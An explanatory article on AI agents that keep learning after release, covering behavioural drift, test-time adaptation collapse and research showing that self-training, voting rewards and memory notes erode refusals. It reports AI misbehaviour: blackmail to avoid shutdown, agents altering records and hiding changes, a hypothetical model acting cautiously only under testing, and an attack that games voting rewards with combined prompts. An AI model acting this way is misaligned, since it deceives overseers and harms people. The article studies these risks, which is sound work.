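# AI agents that keep learning after release: unfamiliar inputs, behavioural drift and safety

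## What does it mean for an agent to keep learning after release?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending email, editing code or steering a robot. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. In continual learning, an agent keeps learning after release, much as a new employee learns on the job, and its experience lastingly changes how it behaves. Until recently most AI systems did not do this, and the usual safety checks assume that a system stops learning before release.

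A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. The network takes in an input as a string of numbers, combines it with layer after layer of weights through multiplication and addition, and produces an answer. During training, a program measures how far off each answer was and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Safety training is the part of this process meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful acts. Developers typically do it late in training, by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles. The resulting behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, not in a separate set of rules, so the weights that let a model write good code also make it refuse to write malware.

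### From a frozen model to a moving one

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it, and then release it. The test results still apply six months after release because the frozen weights keep the system the same as the one the testers examined. Models still improve, but in steps, as the developer collects feedback, trains and tests a successor before users can access it, and then replaces the old model.

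The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, in both cases. Before release, testers ask CodeBot for malware, and it refuses and explains why. It gives limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, adds warnings, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes the tests and is released to programmers.

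Suppose first that CodeBot's weights stay frozen. Six months later, everything the testers found still holds, but CodeBot also has the same faults. Its training ended in January, so it knows nothing about a library released in March, and it repeats a mistake that one team has corrected a hundred times. Faults like these make a strong commercial case for continual learning.

Now suppose CodeBot's weights update each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. It learns the March library and the team's conventions. It also learns more about exploiting vulnerabilities, because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Users who argue with a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so CodeBot learns to comply when users argue, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. It may even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questioning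 typical of a safety test, and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, by month six its behaviour has moved away from that of the released version. This is called behavioural drift, and it means the testers' findings no longer describe the model people are using.

CodeBot is a thought experiment that shows how ordinary use could cause drift. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in real systems and how far the drift goes.

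Researchers have known part of the mechanism for decades, though. When a network learns a series of tasks, each new task tends to change weights that the earlier ones relied on, and performance on the earlier ones falls. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) cites work on it from 1989. People mostly discuss it as a loss of skill, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Learning new tasks can therefore also make a model stop refusing requests it was trained to refuse.

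### Where the learning sits

CodeBot stores what it learns in its weights, but an agent can also store it elsewhere. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places.

An agent can adapt within a single conversation. A chatbot such as ChatGPT works from the text of the exchange so far, so a correction in the second message still affects the twentieth. The effect ends when the session closes. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as the first level of continual learning, but it is a borderline case at best if the definition requires lasting change.

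An agent can also keep a memory store, which is text or data that it writes outside its weights and later reads back. The weights stay frozen, but what the agent reads from the store can change how it acts. ChatGPT's memory feature works this way, and so do the files of reusable instructions, or "skills", that some agents load when a task needs them.

At the deepest level, learning changes the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two levels as already widely used, and changing weights after release as still being researched. Some products already do this, such as the code editor Cursor, whose maker trains its model on users' reactions to the model's suggestions. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale in the most capable models and was probably still some way off.

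The Oxford group reserves the term "learning" for changes to weights and treats memory as looking things up. It makes this distinction for a practical reason, which is that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. That difference is real, but for safety the wider definition, which includes memory, seems more useful. Testing an assistant with an empty memory does not test how it behaves after six months of reading its owner's mail, even if its weights have not changed.

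Deletion is also more complicated in practice than the contrast suggests. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT made from it. To remove one remembered fact, a user may have to find and delete it in the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

### What products on the market do

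When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, it was a list of items that users had asked the chatbot to remember. The newer version continually updates a broader summary and can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models, if a setting that the user controls is on. That information can then slowly affect the model's weights through the older method of stepwise retraining.

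In the autumn of 2026 this kind of memory spread to agents that act without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI released its version, called dots, in September. A dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. Since 2 December, ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide have been able to have one, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and then learns how its user likes to work. The Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes continuous learning from feedback, in which the dot gradually picks up the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards. Both documents describe the result more than the method. Starting from ChatGPT memory suggests that a dot stores what it learns in a memory store rather than in separate model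 weights for each user, but the wording would fit either.

More is public about Muse, the personal agent that Meta released the same month, because users can open the files it keeps. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on the internal instructions in those files, and Meta did not dispute the findings. Every hour, Muse updates its profiles of the user and of people the user has mentioned, including people who have never used it. Every night, it reviews the day's conversations. It tries to infer goals the user has not voiced and tracks which prompts get results. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after ten at night. Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may stay visible in the chat, and the instructions tell Muse not to point this out.

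Muse also has a second channel, which reaches beyond the individual user. Its instructions tell agents on separate machines to "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. That statement doesn't specify whether a lesson ends up in the weights, in the instructions that every Muse receives, or somewhere else. A wrong entry in one user's file mostly affects that user and their contacts, but a wrong lesson that gets into the product could affect all of Muse's users, who numbered about 4 million in early October.

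### Unfamiliar inputs in an open world

Agents need to keep learning after release because they keep meeting things that their training did not cover. Classical machine learning makes a closed-world assumption, which is that every category a system meets in use was already in its training data. Liu and colleagues write this as *Y*<sub>tst</sub> ⊆ *Y*<sub>tr</sub>, where *Y*<sub>tr</sub> is the set of categories in the training data and *Y*<sub>tst</sub> is the set that can turn up in use. In an open world, some categories that turn up in use are missing from the training data, so *Y*<sub>tst</sub> − *Y*<sub>tr</sub> ≠ ∅. More loosely, an open world is any setting, such as a hotel lobby but not a chessboard, where kinds of objects, people, tasks or events can appear that the designers did not list in advance.

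An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from those the system was trained on in a way that matters to the task. Without that last condition, every new photograph would count as OOD, since no two are identical, and a system that recognises regular guests would treat one in a new hat as a stranger.

Distribution shift is the broader term for any change in the inputs an agent receives or in the right responses to them. Different kinds of shift cause quite different problems. In the CodeBot example, *x* is an input and *y* is the right answer.

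Sometimes inputs look new but the right answers stay the same. CodeBot has mostly seen code with comments in English and now gets a project with comments in Korean, but what counts as a bug is the same. P(*x*), the probability of each input, has changed, but P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each answer given the input, has not. The March library is a different case, a new category for which CodeBot has not learned a right answer. In a third case, the input is old but its right answer has changed. A programmer asks which function to use for protecting stored passwords, in exactly the words someone used a year ago, but researchers have since broken the function that was then the standard advice. Now P(*y*|*x*) has changed. Textbooks call this concept drift, a misleading name because the world has changed and not the agent. It is also the hardest of these changes to detect, because the question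 looks normal.

A finer classification came out of SAIL-ON, a programme on AI and novelty at DARPA, the US military's research agency. SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the world outside it, including the other agents there. A working group in the programme then sorted novelties into eight levels. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built an example of each level into a research copy of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Their ordinary version already contains one other agent, Air Turbulence, which pushes passing objects upward.

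| Level | What is new | Example in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | A pig or block in a new colour |
| Agents | Things that act with a purpose | A fan that blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | How other agents behave | Air Turbulence pushes upward harder |
| Interactions | Changing effects of things on one another | Round wooden blocks become magnetic, repelling their own kind and attracting other objects |
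| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| Environments | Conditions that don't depend on any particular thing | Gravity points upward |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to do | Air Turbulence now pushes objects down |
| Events | Series of changes | After the first bird dies, a storm pushes objects to the right |

The table lists ways the world can surprise an agent, since the goals in it belong to other agents and never to the learner. The list includes several kinds of distribution shift. A recoloured pig only looks new, the fan is a new category of object, and stronger turbulence changes which shot works while leaving the scene mostly the same.

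### The loop from surprise to learning

Liu and colleagues use the example of a robot that greets hotel guests to explain how an agent could learn about something new without an engineer's help. The robot knows John and greets him by name. Then a man comes in whom the robot has never seen.

It first has to detect that he is new. The robot compares his face, in the form in which its network encodes it, with the faces of each person it knows, gives every comparison a novelty score, and keeps the lowest. If even the lowest score reaches a set threshold, the face is new. In symbols, the test is

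min<sub>*i*</sub> μ(*h*(*x*′), *h*(*D*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ≥ γ

where *x*′ is the new picture, *D*<sub>*i*</sub> the stored pictures of person *i*, *h* the network's encoding, μ the novelty score and γ the threshold. With made-up numbers: if the man scores 9 against John and 6 against the only other guest on file, and the threshold is 5, the lowest score is 6 and he is a stranger. This procedure finds what Liu and colleagues call absolute novelty. It would miss a familiar thing in an unlikely place, such as a deer in a crowded city street, which they call contextual novelty and which takes some knowledge of what belongs where.

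Next the robot characterises what it has found. It works out whether this is a person or a dog and, if it is a person, whether they are a guest or someone making a delivery. Luggage is a useful clue. A person without any is irrelevant to the task of greeting guests, so the robot should leave them alone. The robot can only describe a new thing in terms of things it already knows, so it needs a good deal of knowledge about the world before it starts.

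The characterisation determines the response. For a guest, the robot says welcome and asks his name. For an animal, it alerts a member of staff. If it can't tell what it sees, it falls back on a low-risk default, which for a greeting robot is to do nothing and for a self-driving car is to slow down or stop. Liu and colleagues want the agent to base every such decision on a risk assessment, and to learn about risk from experience too. If a car has crossed shiny black patches of tar many times without trouble but then skids on one, it should treat the next patch as dangerous.

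Then the robot gathers correct answers to learn from. The guest says his name is David, and the robot takes some pictures of him and labels them "David". An agent with many unfamiliar items would first group them into clusters, each a candidate for a new category. An agent can also get answers without asking a person. A car can copy the car in front or proceed by trial and error, though Liu and colleagues call trial and error extremely challenging in real life, where actions can't be undone.

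Finally, the robot adjusts its model so that it will recognise David the next time he comes in, without retraining on everyone else. This step could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning to recognise David makes the robot stop recognising John. Liu and colleagues also describe a working system that follows this approach, a text interface called CML that matches typed commands to a program's functions and learns during its conversations with users.

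The fourth step of the loop is vulnerable to false labels. In the hotel example, David supplies his own label and nothing checks it, so if a guest gives a false name, the robot stores it as ground truth. The loop also starts only when something looks new. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave aside the other kinds of distribution shift, so an old question whose right answer has changed would not trigger the loop. Muse, according to TIME's account of its instructions, instead revises its profiles every hour, whether or not it has encountered anything unfamiliar.

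## What does an unfamiliar input do to a learner that it does not do to a frozen model?

When a frozen model misreads an unfamiliar input, the error affects only inputs of that kind. A model that keeps learning can turn the same error into training data. It acts on the misreading, receives or generates a label for the input, and updates itself to fit that label. The update also changes how it handles other inputs, including familiar ones it used to get right.

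### A robot that sorts objects by height

A hypothetical household robot decides by height alone which objects on the floor it can drive over. The objects it has labelled "passable" average 2 cm, and those it has labelled "obstacle" average 10 cm. The robot sets its threshold at the midpoint, 6 cm. It drives over anything lower and steers around anything higher.

Then the family gets puppies and puts 5 cm water bowls around the house. The bowls are obstacles, but they fall below the threshold, so the robot drives into them. It has no sensor for spilled water, so it labels them passable. After a few weeks, bowls make up half of the passable examples. The mean of that class rises to (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 cm, and the threshold rises to (3.5 + 10)/2 = 6.75 cm. The robot now also drives into a 6.5 cm plant pot that it had always avoided. A frozen robot would knock over just as many bowls, but it would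 still avoid the plant pot.

The pot is at risk once bowls make up more than a third of the passable examples. If their share is *p*, the threshold is 6 + 1.5*p* cm, which then exceeds the pot's height of 6.5 cm. Pots then start to enter the passable class too. If flat objects, bowls and pots each make up a third of that class, its mean height is 4.5 cm and the threshold is 7.25 cm, even though nothing new has entered the house since the bowls.

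Learning can also help. If the owner instead tells the robot that the bowls are obstacles, and they come to make up half of that class, the obstacle mean falls to 7.5 cm and the threshold to 4.75 cm. The robot then avoids the bowls, while a frozen robot keeps spilling water. Whether the learner does better or worse than the frozen robot depends on where its labels come from.

A bad update can make only one number wrong in the robot. In a neural network, many behaviours share the same weights, so it is much harder to predict which familiar inputs a bad update will affect.

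### Image classifiers that adapt as they go

Researchers have studied this problem for years in work on test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself to the images it receives in use without anyone supplying the right answers.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the classifier's own confidence in place of labels. A classifier gives each possible category *c* a probability *p*<sub>*c*</sub>, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

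*H* = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log *p*<sub>*c*</sub>

With two categories and logarithms to base 2, a fifty-fifty guess has an entropy of 1, a ninety-ten guess about 0.47, and a certain one 0. After each batch of images, Tent adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more confident. It changes only the weights that rescale signals between the network's layers, which are less than 1% of the total. The idea is that confident predictions are right more often, so raising confidence should on the whole move predictions towards the right answer.

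Tent often reduces errors on unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs degraded by noise, blur, bad weather and similar effects, it lowered the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a leading method that prepares the classifier for noise in advance. For a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, Tent cut the error rate on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. But when the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. A likely reason is that a classifier that is wrong about seven images in ten will mostly become more confident in wrong answers.

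Confidence is an even worse guide when the right answer isn't among the options. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" being shown a fox. Because it has no "fox" label, lowering the entropy of its prediction can only make it more confident in one of the two wrong labels.

Errors also build up over time. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested Tent and its successors on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as those in earlier tests, in which one kind of image damage gradually gave way to another. The most relevant successors here are ETA, which skips images that the classifier is unsure about or that resemble ones it has already seen, and EATA, which does the same but also penalises moving the weights away from their starting values. The table gives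 each method's average accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Short test | Long test, easy | Long test, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| Periodic reset | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 |

ETA does very well on the short test, but on the longer test of similar difficulty it ends up far below a frozen classifier. EATA did not fall below the frozen classifier on this network, but it did on a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% against 42.0%.

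Press and colleagues got the best results with a very simple method, which runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 updates. This works because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declines more slowly than it rose, so a reset loses little accuracy and removes the accumulated damage. They also looked for warning signs of collapse, but found that the weights grow enormously only after accuracy has already collapsed, so an operator who watched their size would learn of the problem too late.

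Researchers are still studying the collapse and how to prevent it. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same long-run decline in newer methods and under other kinds of shift, and showed that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that resetting on a fixed schedule suits only tests in which conditions change at regular intervals. Its method resets when it detects a high risk of collapse, and resets more of the network's layers when the estimated risk is more severe.

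Resets are also much less attractive for an agent that people value for what it has learned. An image classifier can readapt to fog in a few minutes, but resetting an assistant could erase six months of learning how a team works.

When a model adapts, one person's inputs can also affect its predictions for others. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that manipulating a small number of incoming images can change the predictions on other, untouched images. This can happen because some methods compute statistics over a whole batch and use them to process every image in it. A frozen classifier that handles each image separately doesn't have this weakness. The paper also explored defences, such as starting from a classifier trained to withstand manipulated images and computing the batch statistics in a way that outliers can't easily distort. But Nguyen (2026),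 in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, describes an attack that existing defences do not reliably stop.

### Language models that grade their own answers

Language models can learn from unlabelled inputs too. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, the model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. The program gives attempts with that answer a reward of 1 and all others 0, then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely.

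A model can improve when it is rewarded for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. *CoRE* (2026) reports that TTRL, which trains models this way, raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is that even a wrong label can produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 15, and in 64 attempts a model answers 12 fourteen times, 15 ten times, and various other wrong numbers forty times. TTRL treats 12, the most common answer, as correct. It wrongly rewards the fourteen attempts that answered 12 and wrongly gives zero to the ten that answered 15, but it correctly gives zero to the other forty. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect.

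This lucky effect can disappear as training continues. Each round makes the answer 12 more common, which leaves fewer other wrong answers to mark down correctly and fewer right answers to win a later vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle and proposes checking attempts with outside tools before counting them. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Researchers can't yet say in general when training without labels will succeed; the question "remains unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026).

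The vote matters for safety because it rewards whatever the model already tends to do, in refusing requests as much as in arithmetic. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* on five small models from the Qwen and Llama families. They applied TTRL to competition maths problems, either alone or mixed with other prompts, and measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the model carried out. In one experiment, the added prompts were 50 ordinary, harmless instructions.

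| Model | Before, % | After maths only, % | After maths and ordinary instructions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 4–5 | 4 | 20 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Training on maths alone made little difference to how many of these harmful requests the models carried out, but all five carried out more when the training also included ordinary instructions. Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general. The evidence is weaker for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, which ended at 25%, because its rate also varied between 21% and 25% during training on maths alone. The rises of 11 to 16 points in three of the other models are harder to attribute to chance.

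Adding openly harmful prompts made most of the models safer. When a model refused most of the time, refusal was the majority answer, so TTRL strengthened it. The smallest Qwen model carried out 27% of one set of harmful requests before TTRL and 5% after. But on another set, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from carrying out 82% of the requests to 94%.

Khattar and colleagues say that TTRL reinforces whatever behaviour dominates, but their own figures don't quite fit that. On the same set, the smallest Qwen model also complied most of the time at first, but its compliance rate fell from 74% to 0%. Their description of the scoring suggests why. TTRL took the last word or so of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end with "I'm sorry" or something similar, whereas harmful responses end in many different ways, which splits their vote. A minority of refusals could therefore win,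 so the safer result was a lucky effect of how answers were scored.

An attacker can make the scoring reward harmful answers instead. When Khattar and colleagues combined a harmful request and a maths problem in a single prompt, a response that answered both could end in a number and win the vote. The largest Llama model had refused nearly every request in one test set, but it came to comply with 45% of them, while its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. A simple filter that gave a reward only when the winning answer was a number worked against plain harmful prompts in one test, but it failed against the combined prompts.

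The models were small, and they were trained without the penalty that developers often use to limit how far a model moves from its original version. The results are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence of how fast a large commercial model would drift.

### How an agent's actions select its data

An agent that acts in the world partly determines what it will see next, and the experiments above leave this out. Press and colleagues showed each classifier a stream of images that didn't depend on its answers, and Khattar and colleagues gave each model a fixed mix of prompts.

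Suppose the household robot meets soft toys that are 7 cm tall and safe to drive over. They are taller than its original threshold of 6 cm, so it steers around them and labels them obstacles. If they make up half of the obstacle examples, the mean height of that class falls to 8.5 cm and the threshold to 5.25 cm. The robot now also steers around a 5.5 cm cushion it used to cross. Because it never drives over a toy, it never gets evidence that the toys are safe to drive over.

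An overly cautious agent therefore tends to stay that way, because it avoids the situations that would show its caution was unnecessary. An overly bold agent does get evidence of its mistakes, but only if it can detect the harm. A robot that felt a jolt when it hit a bowl could learn to avoid bowls, but one that can't sense the spill records a successful crossing. Similarly, an agent that edits code can learn quickly from a bug that makes a test fail at once, but a security hole might go unnoticed for a year.

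Statisticians call this sample selection bias: the way data is collected makes it unrepresentative. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting dataset whose makers discard illegible characters, although people will continue to write them. A learning agent's own behaviour excludes some data, and each update can change which data it excludes.

An agent's behaviour can also change who uses it. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, starts helping with exploits a little more readily, people who want exploits may use it more, and people it refuses may go elsewhere. The share of such requests in its training data would then rise without anyone planning it. Khattar and colleagues warn that small shifts in the mix of prompts can make a model less safe or worse at reasoning. An agent that changes its own mix of prompts could therefore keep drifting in the same direction. This is an inference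 from how the loop works, and fixed streams of test data can't be used to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

An agent could break out of the loop by occasionally trying what it would normally avoid. The robot, for example, could nudge a soft toy now and then. But if an agent has access to a bank account or a hospital's records, the experiment could do harm that far outweighs the value of what the agent learns.

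### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

An agent's first response to an unfamiliar situation matters more if the agent will learn from it, because self-training may strengthen that response whether it is safe or harmful. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent's safe behaviour has to extend beyond the situations in its training.

Safety training doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that leading models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the problem in Claude 4 to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the dilemmas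 the model could use tools and act on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues think that in such gaps a model falls back on patterns from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained on situations very similar to the test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining the harmful option reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a dataset nearly three times as large.

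They got the same result with examples much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This took only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the test-like examples. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

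On a broader audit that neither kind of training had targeted, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. A low blackmail score was therefore not enough to show that the problem was solved.

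Safety training can therefore carry over surprisingly far, from giving advice to taking action. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports this. AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers had already described these faults and could measure them, which makes them a much easier target than a situation nobody has thought of.

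People who look for such situations still find failures. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic researchers explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A search for failures can't establish how common they are. Some failures have also happened outside simulations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's effort to understand what happens inside its models, gives this as a reason to investigate root causes. One of several possible causes is that safety training carries over poorly.

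For an agent that keeps learning, good behaviour also has to survive later updates. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning, but they had chosen training tasks to make the model more harmless. An agent that learns on the job would train on whatever its users asked for. In experiments by Khattar and colleagues, 50 ordinary instructions among the maths problems were enough to make several models more willing to do harm.

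## Can harmless experience make an agent less safe?

Practice on harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful ones. Researchers have seen this in agents that retrain their weights and in agents whose weights never change, although some agents in these experiments stayed as safe as before or became safer. A short calculation shows how retraining an agent's weights on one task can damage its behaviour on another.

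### How practice at a task can weaken refusals

Training reduces a loss, a number that falls as a model improves. Let *T* be the loss on the task an agent is practising, such as writing code. Let *S* be a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests. Both depend on the same weights, θ.

The gradient ∇*T* lists, for each weight, how fast *T* rises as that weight increases. A training step reduces *T* by moving every weight a little in the opposite direction:

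θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η∇*T*

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a small step, calculus gives the approximate effect on the safety loss:

*S*(θ<sub>new</sub>) − *S*(θ) ≈ −η (∇*S* · ∇*T*)

The expression in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. If it is positive, the step that improves the agent's coding also makes it safer. If it is zero, the step barely changes safety. If it is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the step makes the agent better at coding but less safe.

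Suppose a network has only two weights, with ∇*S* = (2, 1), ∇*T* = (1, −4) and a learning rate of 0.001. The step lowers the first weight by 0.001, which reduces the safety loss by 0.002. It raises the second weight by 0.004, which increases the safety loss by 0.004, so the net effect is a rise of 0.002. The formula gives the same answer, since the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−4) = −2, and −0.001 × (−2) = 0.002.

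That is a tiny change. A common choice for *S* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. A model that refuses 99% of the time then has a safety loss of about 0.01, and one such step lowers its refusal rate to 98.8%. In a test with 400 harmful requests, that is less than one extra failure on average. But after 200 steps with the same conflict, the safety loss is about 0.41 and the model refuses only 66% of the time.

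Real gradients change from one step to the next, so the damage need not grow linearly and may hardly show at first. If safety training has brought *S* to a minimum, ∇*S* is close to zero, and so is the dot product. The change in *S* then depends mainly on curvature, which the approximation leaves out. Near a minimum, *S* rises roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If the first step raises *S* by only 0.00001, then 200 equal steps in the same direction raise it by about 200² × 0.00001 = 0.4. The total is the same as in the previous example, where the first step did 200 times as much damage. Since no small change to the weights can lower *S* from a minimum, even a task unrelated to safety can do harm if it moves weights that refusals depend on.

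The calculation shows what happens when a task conflicts with safety, but only experiments can show how often real tasks do. There is some reason to expect conflicts, because most tasks reward a model for doing what someone asked, and refusing means not doing it. Developers can also preserve safety by using the dot product to find and leave out the training examples that conflict with it most.

### Models that practise on problems they set themselves

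In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways an agent can change itself. It can train its weights, add to its memory store, build or download tools, or rearrange its workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. They ran safety tests on agents that had changed in each of these ways, and for most of them compared the results with tests from before the change.

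To study changes to a model's weights, Shao and colleagues examined Absolute-Zero, a training method in which a language model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. A program runs the solutions to check them, and the model learns from the results without any outside data. The researchers tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after this training. The table gives the percentage of responses that an automated judge rated safe on three sets of harmful requests.

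| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 |

All twelve figures fell, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Refusals of malware requests fell much further. The two coding models refused 50 and 52 of 160 such requests before training, and 1 and 8 afterwards.

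The researchers also trained the two smaller models themselves for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps to see how the decline unfolded. Safety trended downward throughout. This is consistent with many small conflicts between gradients, but Shao and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it doesn't confirm that explanation.

These models gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests before they had practised anything, so the experiment shows weak safety behaviour getting weaker. A Llama model with 70 billion weights is a better test, because its developer, Meta, had already trained it to behave as an assistant. The Llama model also became less safe after practising on planning tasks in environments that a language model had made up.

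SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, learned from exercises that became harder as it improved. Afterwards, the share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on a test with 140 cases. On phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, the share rose from 18% to 71%. On tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, it fell from 44% to 13%.

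Some of the overall increase could come from greater skill, since an agent that gets better at using a computer will also complete more of the harmful tasks it attempts. But Shao and colleagues separately used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the agent intended to act unsafely, and unsafe intent also rose in most categories. In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but after its training, the agent opened an image editor and began the task.

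The researchers then tried to repair the smallest general model with a short round of safety training. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%.

### Notes that weaken refusals

An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies based on its past attempts. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and had it work through 50 real software problems in three rounds. Then they asked the model for malware 160 times, with and without the resulting strategies in its prompt.

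Without the strategies, the model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%). With them, it refused 87 (54.4%), and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks; the judge's scale has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant or only partly works. Unlike the models in the Absolute-Zero experiment, this one refused almost everything at first, and the strategies, which were notes about fixing bugs, cut its refusals by nearly half.

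Shao and colleagues did not test whether the content of the notes mattered. Long prompts can make language models less reliable, so perhaps any few paragraphs of text would have weakened the effect of the model's safety training.

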